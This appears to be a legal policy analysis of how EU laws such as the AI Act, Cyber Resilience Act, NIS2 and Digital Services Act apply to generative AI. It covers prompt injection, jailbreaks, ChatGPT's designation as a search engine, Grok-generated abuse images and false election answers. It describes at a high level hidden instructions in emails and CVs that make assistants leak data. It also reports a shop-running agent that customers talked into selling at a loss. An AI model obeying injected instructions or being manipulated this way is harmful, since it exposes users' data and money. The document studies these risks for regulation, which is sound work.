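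In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect unreleased model weights from outside thieves and disloyal employees, and to use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send a first report within five days, compared with 24 hours for an actively exploited vulnerability under the CRA. Following the code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, but the European Union notes in the 2026 amendments that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity.

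Article 55 mainly addresses dangers other than the mail leak. Its cybersecurity duty is meant to stop people from stealing a powerful model or getting round its safeguards, and its other duties concern large-scale harm. The code concentrates on four such harms: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A stranger who uses a hidden instruction to obtain one woman's invoices causes none of these. A provider could protect its weights well and still sell access to a model that follows the instruction in the stranger's email.

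Article 55 is more useful against jailbreaks, which fit the CRA poorly. For instance, a provider that follows the code must consider whether a jailbroken model could help someone attack a power grid. The AI Act therefore covers the worst jailbreaks of the most capable models, and the CRA covers injections that steal users' data where there is a product.

Nolte and colleagues criticise Article 55 for lacking a robustness requirement. They also note that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no robustness or cybersecurity duty. If Ostra's model is one of these, Heron has to make its recruitment tool robust and secure even though the model's provider has no such duty.

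The 2026 amendments give Heron some help. Under Article 25, Heron and Ostra must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance Heron needs to comply. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can also ask the original provider about its known limitations and failure modes. The provider can avoid that duty by clearly stating that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use. Breaches of either duty can now lead to fines. Marlin, whose travel app is not high-risk, gets none of this help and must rely on whatever contract Ostra will accept.

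| What the company provides | Security duties under the AI Act | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, such as Heron's tool | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and adversarial examples | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, protection of the model and its infrastructure | Since 2 August 2025 |
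| Other general-purpose model | None, though the provider generally has documentation duties | No date |
| Ordinary chatbot | None, though transparency duties apply | No date |

The European Commission's FAQ on the AI Act cites an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The estimate dates from when the original proposal was being prepared, before ChatGPT existed, and it counts systems regardless of how many people use them. It still reflects the Act's design, which regulates a minority of uses heavily and leaves most of the rest alone.

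### The compute threshold

A common rule of thumb is to estimate a model's training operations by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens, and the result by six. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its provider has to comply with Article 55.

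Computing power is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model a year later with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model.

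That may be acceptable for systemic risk, because the Act addresses capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and last year's capabilities may no longer be among them. But attackers can steal data through a model that is not unusually capable. If 5,000 companies build email assistants on a cheap, two-year-old model, a successful prompt injection against it could do more damage than one against a better model that few people use. Novelli and colleagues are therefore right that compute is a poor basis for security duties, even if it is a reasonable first test for the dangers Article 55 was meant to address.

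The Commission can partly correct for this without new legislation. It can change the threshold by delegated act or designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can also be decisive. But a designated provider would have to meet all the duties in Article 55, which is a lot to impose on a small company if the only concern is prompt injection.

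### Whether the duties fit agents

AI agents make the gap more important because they act on a user's behalf with little supervision, so a manipulated agent can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. The AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them, but describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

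An agent can fall within those definitions without being subject to any of the Act's security duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It argues that the Act assumes a system has clear limits at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable, and each duty can be assigned to a clearly defined party. Suppose the woman who uses Ostra's assistant for email also connects it to her bank account. A hidden instruction could now cost her money, even though Ostra has changed nothing.

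Even where Article 15 applies, its categories may not suit an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Improved models did much better in Anthropic's offices later that year, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

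A shop like this is not a high-risk use, but if an agent doing high-risk work failed in the same way, it would be hard to say which part of Article 15 its provider had breached. The customers had permission to talk to the agent, so they were hardly unauthorised outsiders. Accuracy is difficult to measure when a price has no single correct value. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to the problem but doubt that developers can easily make agents robust.

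They also find that the Act itself contains little on malicious misuse, whereas the code of practice requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. Much of the protection for agents built on the most capable models therefore depends on a voluntary code. The 2025 models in the shop experiment are out of date, and better ones may be harder to persuade to accept a bad deal. That would reduce failures, but the Act would still not establish who is responsible for those that remain.

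### Later dates and missing standards

Under the original AI Act, Article 15 would have applied to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The amendments postponed it by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and by 12 months for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Heron's tool must therefore comply from December 2027, when the CRA's design requirements also start. Until then, neither law will require Heron to protect its tool against hidden text in CVs.

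Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If Heron first sells its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying with Article 15 unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage improvements. A defence that works in 2027 may fail against the attacks of 2029. If Heron then rebuilt the tool to separate CVs from the model's instructions, it could lose the exemption and have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

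The European Union attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of standards. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and providers need technical standards to work out what that means for a given system. In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on the AI Act's main requirements, including cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI has been working on the cybersecurity standard. But in July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force, legislators still described the standards as delayed.

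ETSI, which is also drafting the CRA's browser standard, has made more progress. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. ETSI wrote it outside the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows the standard has good evidence of taking care, but the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15 only if the EU cites it in the Official Journal for that purpose.

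The amendments also require the Commission to request standards that would help manufacturers comply jointly with the AI Act and the product laws in its Annex I. The CRA is not one of those laws, so the request need not cover it. Heron may have to work out for itself how a CRA standard and an AI Act standard fit together, even though Article 12 lets it use one declaration for both laws.

### What remains uncovered

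NIS2 covers some of the cloud services that the CRA leaves out, including software that people use online. According to recital 12 of the CRA, NIS2 applies to these services if the provider is at least medium-sized. This generally means that the company has 50 or more employees, or has fewer but its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. NIS2 also covers online search engines, under a definition close to the DSA's, so it probably applies to ChatGPT's search function.

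A company under NIS2 must manage risks to the systems it uses to provide its services, handle vulnerabilities and report significant incidents. An authority could argue that a model on the company's servers is one of those systems, and that an email leak caused by a hidden instruction is an incident. But NIS2 regulates how an organisation manages security. Unlike the CRA, it does not prohibit releasing a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities or require a declaration of conformity. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country applies it through its own legislation, so the duties can vary.

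Suppose three companies each offer an assistant that reads email, and all of them offer it only through a website:

- A large company with a systemic-risk model has duties under Article 55 and NIS2. Neither directly requires an assistant that resists hidden instructions, although an authority could try to derive such a duty from NIS2.
- A company with 200 employees and a smaller model has only NIS2.
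- A company with 20 employees, a turnover of €3 million and a smaller model has no security duties under any of the three laws.

All three still have to comply with the GDPR, which requires appropriate security for personal data. A woman's emails are personal data, so even the smallest company must take reasonable steps to protect them. The GDPR is less useful if the assistant leaks a company's designs or deletes its files and no personal data are involved. It also applies to whoever processes the data, which may not include a developer that only published a model for others to run.

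The CRA would probably cover a model behind its developer's own phone app, so the gap is wider for companies that sell a model only as a service to other businesses. Marlin must secure its travel app under the CRA, and Ostra, which trains the model, may have NIS2 duties for its servers. But if the model has no systemic risk and Ostra has no products of its own, none of the three laws expressly requires Ostra to make the model harder to manipulate.

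Jailbreaks of smaller models are also largely uncovered. A user who gets such a model to write a fraud letter usually breaches none of the security properties in Annex I, and Article 55 does not apply. The fraud is a crime, but the provider has no general duty under these laws to make the model refuse. As smaller models become more capable, they will enable more of the misuse that Article 55 is meant to prevent, but the article will not cover them unless the Commission designates them or changes the threshold.

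## Which generative AI services the Digital Services Act covers

The DSA applies to a generative AI service mainly when the service searches the web for its users, as ChatGPT does, or when a company has built it into a platform or search engine that the DSA already covers, as X did with Grok. Most other generative AI services have light duties under the DSA or none, because they generate their own content and the DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry content that other people supply.

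### Why a chatbot is an awkward intermediary

The DSA defines three kinds of intermediary service: mere conduits, which transmit information; caching services, which copy it temporarily; and hosts, which store it at a user's request. In each case the information comes from a user of the service, not from its provider.

In 2023, Hacker and colleagues argued that large generative models are not hosting services because the user supplies only the prompt and the provider's system writes the answer, as Lorente and Gardhouse explain. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about Lotte, a teacher in Ghent, and it falsely replies that a court convicted her of theft in 2019. No website makes that claim; it came from the provider's own system. Hacker and colleagues cited a 2011 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose its protection as a host if it helps sellers promote their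 offers, because it is then no longer neutral. A provider whose system writes the entire text is even less neutral.

The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to be a conduit, a cache or a host. Barata also expected difficulties with the DSA's rules on content policies, because AI companies build part of their policy into the system instead of writing it down.

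The difference also affects liability. The exemption for hosts covers information that a user provided, and recital 18 of the DSA rules it out for information that comes from the provider itself. If Lotte sued, the chatbot's provider would therefore have a weak claim to the exemption. She could still lose, because the exemption only protects against liability that arises under other law, such as national rules on defamation.

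The exemption fits better where a user did supply the claim. ChatGPT lets paying users create "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files. If someone published one whose instructions described Lotte as a thief, OpenAI would be storing that user's words and could claim a host's protection for them. It is less clear whether the protection would extend to the sentences the model then wrote from those instructions.

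### Hosting service or online platform

Lorente and Gardhouse answer Hacker and colleagues by looking at what users put into ChatGPT. They accept that the model's output does not meet the definition of hosting. But OpenAI stores prompts so that users can revisit or continue a conversation, and it stores the instructions and files behind custom GPTs. Users provide all of this and, Lorente and Gardhouse argue, at least implicitly ask OpenAI to store it.

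The argument is convincing for custom GPTs, whose creators upload material so that it will be stored. It is weaker for prompts, because someone who types a question wants an answer, and the stored copy is a by-product. If storing prompts made a service a host, an online translator that keeps earlier texts would be one too, as would a large share of internet services.

To be an online platform, a host must also spread the stored information to the public at the user's request. Under Recital 14, this means making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people without further action by the user. An ordinary conversation with ChatGPT does not meet this test. Users can create a link that lets anyone who has it read a conversation, but Lorente and Gardhouse think this is also insufficient because ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations. They note that Meta goes further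 by letting people publish their exchanges with its chatbot.

Custom GPTs usually pass the test, since any registered user can find the public ones through a search in ChatGPT. Part of ChatGPT is therefore probably an online platform already. But OpenAI does not publish the number of people who use custom GPTs, so nobody else can tell whether that part reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU.

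A company can be an intermediary for only part of what it does. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled on a challenge by the fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. The court held that Zalando was an online platform only for the other sellers' offers. But Zalando could not show which customers had seen those offers, so the Commission could count all of them. The ruling supports treating ChatGPT as an intermediary for only some of its functions. It also suggests that a provider may have all its users counted if it cannot show which ones used the intermediary functions.

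### Search engine

Under Article 3(j), an online search engine is an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results in any format. ChatGPT with web search matches most of this definition. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, it uses outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners, and publishers can keep their sites out of its results with the same kinds of technical signals they use for Google. These gaps in coverage don't matter much, because "in principle" allows for them. Google has gaps too, as it indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

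Article 3(j) is difficult to apply to chatbots because it defines a search engine as an intermediary service. A chatbot that is not an intermediary therefore cannot be a search engine, however well it searches. The DSA does not specify which of the three kinds of intermediary a search engine is. The Council wanted to list search engines separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final text left this out. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines are hosts because they store queries. Schaal and colleagues argue similarly on Verfassungsblog that a chatbot is a host because it stores users' feedback to personalise its results.

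A simpler argument for treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that legislators named search engines in the DSA even though Google Search did not fit neatly into the three kinds of intermediary service either, so a service that meets the rest of the definition should not be excluded for the same poor fit. Critics can reply that Google's links lead to other people's pages, while ChatGPT generates new text. This difference has narrowed since Google began placing AI-written summaries above its links.

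The case for treating a chatbot as a search engine is much weaker if it answers only from its training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the model's parameters function as an index, and they cite research in which models retrieved many facts through simple mathematical operations on their internal representations. But such a chatbot cannot find pages published after its training, and it usually cannot tell the user which page a fact came from. The DSA's definition of a search engine's active users also refers to information that the service has "indexed". The AI Act recital that supporters cite describes a chatbot that searches websites, so it gives little support for covering one that doesn't.

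The choice between these categories affects whether Lotte can require OpenAI to deal with her complaint. The DSA's procedure for reporting illegal content applies to hosting services. If a search engine counts as a hosting service, she can use that procedure to notify OpenAI of the false conviction, and OpenAI must deal with her notice. If it does not, she may have no such right against the search function, even though OpenAI has the DSA's heaviest duties for the same product.

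### The designation of ChatGPT

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. A year later it reported that the function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2025, and the Commission confirmed that it was considering a designation. In February 2026 a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation were one service or two and, if two, whether this would leave gaps in the rules, according to MLex.

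OpenAI's figure had risen by about a third, to 159.1 million, by the time ChatGPT was designated on 31 August. That puts ChatGPT above Microsoft's Bing (119 million) and below Google Search (364 million) on the European Commission's list of designated services, as updated on 6 November 2026. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

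The Commission has published little of its reasoning. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The press release does not explain what kind of intermediary ChatGPT is, or how much of the hybrid service the designation covers. The decision itself might, but the Commission had not published it by 6 November.

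In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, a statement for the German Science Media Center, the legal scholar Mast (2026) considers the classification defensible but adds that its consequences depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from a conventional search engine. The classification at least avoids implying that a model's output is third-party material, an implication Stan thinks a platform designation would have carried.

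No legal challenge by OpenAI appears to be public as of early December 2026. A company has two months and ten days from notification to challenge such a decision in the General Court, so the deadline was probably around 10 November. The court can take several weeks to publish notice of a new case, so a challenge may have been filed but not yet made public. A challenge would not suspend OpenAI's duties unless the court ordered it.

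#### What begins in January 2027

Once OpenAI's extra duties begin, the Commission will supervise it together with Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU company is based in Ireland. Two of the duties, apart from the risk assessments and audits, are likely to produce new public information.

Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe weeks before the designation. OpenAI will have to publish a searchable archive of these advertisements and consider the advertising system in its risk assessment.

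The other concerns researchers' access to data. Researchers without the approval needed to request internal data still have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. That right is less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network, where anyone can see a public post. Each ChatGPT answer appears to one person, so researchers who want to know what it tells voters will mostly need approval or have to question ChatGPT themselves.

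The designation may also matter under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of large technology companies. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission decided in July 2026 that Google's duty to share search data with rivals can extend to chatbots that search the web, if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that if OpenAI meets the thresholds, it could itself later become a "gatekeeper", the law's term for the companies it regulates most strictly.

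#### Whether conversation without search counts

Stan reports an example from Politico in which the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses with it whom to vote for. Misinformation could appear in that discussion too.

The answer depends on Article 34, which requires a very large service to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems. The DSA does not define a related system. OpenAI will first decide what counts as one when it writes its risk assessment, and its auditors and the Commission can then disagree.

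There are good reasons to include conversation. The same model writes both conversational and search answers and switches between them automatically, so a user can move from one to the other without noticing. The Commission also said the designation lets it investigate the functionalities behind the services and "any related system", where applicable.

On the other side, the phrase "related systems" most naturally describes systems that support the designated service, such as recommendation or advertising systems. In ChatGPT, the search function supports the conversation, not the other way round. If sharing a model were enough, every product that used the same model as a large search engine would become a related system, and the 45 million threshold would lose much of its purpose. The Commission has also designated apps for only one of their parts before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it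 designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

The number of people affected is also uncertain. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* and other accounts treat the 159.1 million as users of the search function. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches in response to 46% of prompts. If each prompt independently had that chance, someone who sent five prompts in a month would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.54⁵) of triggering at least one search. Most ChatGPT users would then also be search users. In practice, searches are probably concentrated among people who ask about current facts, and someone who uses ChatGPT only to polish letters may never trigger one. Lorente and Gardhouse would count all ChatGPT users because the model, not the user, determines when a search runs.

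Even on a narrow reading, OpenAI cannot assess its search function without assessing the model that selects the sources and writes the answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore expect Article 34 to bring much of ChatGPT under scrutiny, from training data to the ranking of sources. If OpenAI trained the model to be more careful about elections, ChatGPT's conversations without search would probably improve too. The narrow reading matters more for risks that arise mainly in conversation, such as a chatbot flattering a user into trusting whatever it says.

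### Models inside a service the DSA already covers

A chatbot built into an already designated service does not need its own designation. In October 2025 the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the DSA in this way, according to Agence Europe. A Commission source later told the agency that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

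This route avoids most of the argument about who created the content. Article 34 concerns risks from a service's design and functioning, so the Commission only has to show that the risk arises from the platform or a related system. It does not have to decide whether a picture that Grok made at a user's request counts as the user's content or the company's.

#### Grok and X

X, which has 115.1 million monthly users in the EU, has offered Grok on its platform since 2024. Users can generate text and images with it and get background information on posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated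 and spread on X.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission the special risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation from December 2023 to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok, according to PPC Land. Grok may therefore affect what people see on X even if they never ask it anything.

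The investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026, and the Commission's November list shows no preliminary findings on Grok. X received a €120 million fine in December 2025, before these proceedings began.

Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentions Grok as a possible risk. One of them classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok's three variants, and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. If companies can leave a product out of their reports by treating it as separate, they decide for themselves how far the DSA extends.

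The Commission's decision may therefore also matter for ChatGPT, because it could explain for the first time what makes an AI model a "related system". It will be less helpful for standalone chatbots. Grok posts replies and pictures on X, where other users see and share them, but a user who generates the same picture with a standalone app does so outside X. Bassini and Palumbo described this paradox.

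The AI Act's new ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, and Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The Grok images strongly support that view for child sexual abuse material, since nobody doubts that it is illegal or that X has to manage the risk of its spread, but they are weaker evidence about false statements, most of which are lawful.

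#### AI answers in Google Search

Google Search has been designated as a very large online search engine under the DSA since April 2023, so its AI-written summaries needed no new designation. If one of them called Lotte a thief, the error would come from a function of the designated service, and Google's duty to assess risks would clearly apply. This case is simpler than ChatGPT because Google added the model to an existing search engine.

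The Commission has so far made limited use of this power. It sent Google Search and Bing questions about generative AI in March 2024, and sent Microsoft a further request about Bing that May. By November 2026, it had not opened formal proceedings against either search engine.

Approved researchers may learn more through the data access the DSA gives them. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is using this access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a study in which Google users who saw an AI summary were almost half as likely to click on a link as those who did not. The investigation could show whether the DSA gives outsiders enough data to study a model's answers before researchers try the same with ChatGPT.

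### What remains outside

The table shows how the DSA probably applies to generative AI that is neither designated nor part of a designated service.

| Service | Likely position under the DSA | What the DSA leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with web search and fewer than 45 million monthly users | Search engine with basic duties | Risk assessment, mitigation, audits and researchers' access to data |
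| Assistant or companion without web search | At most a host of what users type or upload | The model's answers |
| Standalone image, video or voice generator | At most a host, or a platform if it has a public gallery | The making of the content |
| Model interface sold to developers | At most a host of customers' files | Answers in the customers' apps |
| Open weights | No service by the developer; the download site is a host | What people generate with their own copies |

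#### Smaller assistants

ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot on the Commission's list in November 2026. If the Commission's reasoning is right, rival chatbots that search the web are probably search engines too, and would have to publish their EU user numbers every six months. The Commission uses these numbers to identify services that may have crossed the threshold.

The threshold applies to each service separately. Two assistants with 40 million users each would both stay below it, even if they ran on the same model and repeated the same false claim about an election to 80 million people. The rule suits social networks, which have separate users and posts, but it fits less well when many services' errors come from the same source.

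#### Assistants without search

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or role play, have little need for web search. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes standalone chatbots such as Character.AI as in a regulatory grey zone. If such an app lets users publish characters they have written, it may be an online platform for those characters, by the same reasoning as for custom GPTs, though the conversations would still be private.

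The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would set separate rules for part of this group. AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), this duty would also apply to "general conversational chatbots". It would not cover false answers, and the proposal is not yet law.

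#### Image, video and voice generators

An image-generation website that sends each picture only to the person who requested it does not spread anything to the public. If someone uses it to fake a photograph of a minister taking a bribe, the DSA becomes relevant mainly when that person posts the picture. A very large social network must then deal with the risk, whichever program made the picture.

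On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not sufficiently assessed the tactics that scammers repeatedly use, including generated or manipulated images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. Meta can still contest these findings.

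Controlling generated content where it is distributed works for every generator, including those whose makers are unknown. But it does nothing about fakes that never appear on a large platform, such as a grandson's cloned voice used to defraud his grandmother by telephone, or a fake recording of a mayor sent through private messages on the eve of an election.

#### Developer interfaces and open weights

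Suppose Ostra sells access to its model, and the travel company Marlin uses it in an app that answers customers' questions. Under recital 77 of the DSA, only people who engage with a specific service count as its active users. Marlin's customers engage with Marlin's app, so they would probably not count towards a user threshold for Ostra. The app is neither a search engine nor an online platform, because it doesn't search all websites or publish its customers' messages. If it wrongly tells travellers that a country has dropped its visa requirement, neither company has a duty under the DSA to assess the risk of such errors, even if thousands of similar apps give the same answer.

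The developer of an open-weight model may not be providing any service once people have downloaded it. The website that distributes the model stores the file for the developer and offers it to the public, so it is a host and usually an online platform. It would have to deal with a notice that a particular file is illegal, for example because someone had trained the model to produce sexual images of a real woman. Its duties concern the file it hosts, and it has no control over copies that people have already downloaded or what they generate with them on their own computers.

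## What the Digital Services Act can do about false but lawful content

Most false statements, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, are legal in the EU. They become illegal when they cause particular kinds of harm, as in defamation or fraud, or when a country bans a specific falsehood, as several do with Holocaust denial. Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines content as illegal only if it breaches EU law or a national law compatible with EU law. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, its answer is usually not illegal content under this definition.

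Most misinformation is lawful, so the DSA's rules on illegal content don't cover it. The DSA's systemic-risk duties for very large services do cover lawful falsehoods, but they rarely determine what should happen to a single false answer.

### Notices, trusted flaggers and liability

Suppose a chatbot falsely says that Lotte, the teacher in Ghent, was convicted of theft, and tells Aoife, a voter in Cork, that she can register until Friday when the deadline is Wednesday.

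The claim about Lotte may be defamatory. If the chatbot counts as a hosting service, she can send its provider a notice that explains why the claim is illegal and where it appears. If a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the notice counts as making the provider aware of it, and the provider must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. Online platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which national regulators appoint.

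Aoife could also send a notice, but the provider could agree that the date is wrong and still close the case, because no law forbids posting a mistaken deadline. A trusted flagger could not help her, since its notices get priority only when they concern illegal content. The liability rules make no difference, because the provider needs no protection from liability for lawful content.

Accuracy checks are compatible with the DSA's ban on general monitoring, because a provider can test its chatbot with its own questions without reading users' conversations.

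A company can also ban lawful falsehoods in its terms of use, but it remains free to drop the ban.

### How the risk duties apply to a chatbot

The duty to assess systemic risks covers lawful as well as illegal content. Under Recital 84, very large services should consider lawful information that contributes to these risks and pay particular attention to misleading content, including disinformation. For false answers, the main risks are to civic discourse, elections and public health.

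A chatbot that gives a wrong voting deadline might lose one person their vote, but the error becomes a systemic risk because the same model answers everyone. If 3 million people asked a chatbot how to vote in the month before an election, and 1% got a wrong date or place, 30,000 people would be misinformed. If a fifth of them relied on the answer, 6,000 might lose their vote.

Article 34 requires companies to consider the severity and probability of each risk, and regional and linguistic differences. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time overall might be wrong 0.5% of the time in English and 8% of the time in Latvian, so an assessment that reported only the average would hide the greater risk to Latvian-speaking voters.

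A company might also focus its risk assessment on how people misuse its service. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study of platforms' risk assessments by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, used four benchmarks, including whether companies treat risks as structural or as misuse. A user who asks a chatbot for propaganda is misusing it, but a chatbot's confident guess about a deadline is a structural risk because it comes from the service itself. *Beyond Disinformation* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025), an earlier article from the same organisations, criticised the first round of assessments for ignoring the real threats to democracy. OpenAI could make the same mistake if its assessment described foreign influence campaigns at length and said little about ordinary election questions.

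#### Measures the Commission could require

Article 35 requires the company to act on the risks it has found. Recital 84 mentions algorithmic amplification and curation, which Vermeulen and Lemoine compare to the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

For a question like Aoife's, OpenAI could make ChatGPT look up the deadline on the electoral authority's website, link to the page, and decline to guess if it finds no official date. ChatGPT could also check that the page supports its answer, since models can misread sources. For medical questions, it could give more weight to medicines regulators than to anonymous websites.

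Accuracy testing would show whether such measures work. OpenAI could write 500 questions about voting in each country, take the correct answers from the electoral authorities, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model. If the model answered 500 randomly chosen questions without error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level (3/*n* for *n* questions). If 3 million people each asked one question, up to about 18,000 answers could then be wrong. The test would also be weak evidence of accuracy on questions unlike those in the sample.

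Many of the technical remedies that Novelli and colleagues propose could serve as mitigation measures under the current DSA, without a duty to remove lawful content. Examples include connecting models to authoritative databases and having several models debate an answer before the user sees it.

The Commission could also ask how a provider marks realistic fake images and recordings, and whether users can easily report them. Article 35's example of marking doesn't cover text, but the article's list of measures is open-ended, so the Commission could still ask for clearer warnings about errors in written answers.

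#### What the Commission could not require

The Commission could not order ChatGPT to tell users that a minister had lied, or to stop repeating a lawful opinion about immigration. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on freedom of expression only if a law provides for them, and Article 35 does not list lawful opinions that a service must suppress. If the Commission drew up such a list while supervising a company, it would be making law without the power to do so. Its legal position is much stronger when it asks for sources, tests or warnings that apply regardless of which political party benefits.

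Accuracy tests come close to this limit because someone has to decide which answers are correct. An electoral authority can settle when registration closes, but no authority can settle whether a tax cut raised wages, and anyone who wrote the official answer would be taking a side. On disputed questions like that one, a company could test whether the chatbot represents its sources faithfully and mentions serious disagreement, although a chatbot that passed could still repeat a source's mistake.

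The duties also do not give users a right to a correct answer. Aoife can complain to the national regulator, and the DSA allows users to seek compensation for damage caused by a breach. But to get compensation, she would have to show that the provider had breached a duty, for instance by ignoring tests in which its chatbot often got deadlines wrong, and that the breach had caused her harm for which a court could award compensation.

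#### Audits and outside researchers

The DSA requires a very large service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties, so a chatbot's test results would matter more than any single answer. But the DSA sets no acceptable error rate, so if 2% of a chatbot's answers about polling places were wrong, one auditor might accept that and another might find the company's measures ineffective.

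The first very large platforms completed their risk assessments in August 2023 but did not publish them until November 2024. If OpenAI keeps to a similar timetable, its first report will appear in spring 2028.

Approved researchers can ask for internal data earlier. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, researchers can use this data to judge whether OpenAI's measures are adequate as well as to study the risks. For example, a researcher could request error rates by language from before and after a model update, which would avoid much of the privacy problem with requesting the conversations themselves.

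### Election guidelines and the disinformation code

The DSA leaves the details to non-binding instruments. The most relevant to chatbots is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which covers risks to elections and includes a section on generative AI. It recommends that AI answers about elections rely on official sources where possible, and that any references be accurate. It also recommends that companies warn users about possible errors, point them to authoritative information, have people try to provoke harmful election answers before release, and measure factual accuracy afterwards.

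These recommendations match Aoife's case closely, even though the European Commission published them more than two years before it designated ChatGPT. They are not binding, so a company may choose other measures, but the Commission expects it to show that those measures work equally well. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to follow the recommendations or to keep good evidence that its own measures work as well.

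The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began as a voluntary code in 2018. Companies and civil society groups strengthened it in 2022, and it has been a code of conduct under the DSA since July 2025. Signatories choose among commitments to cut off advertising money for disinformation, act against fake accounts, help users judge what they see, and support researchers and fact-checkers.

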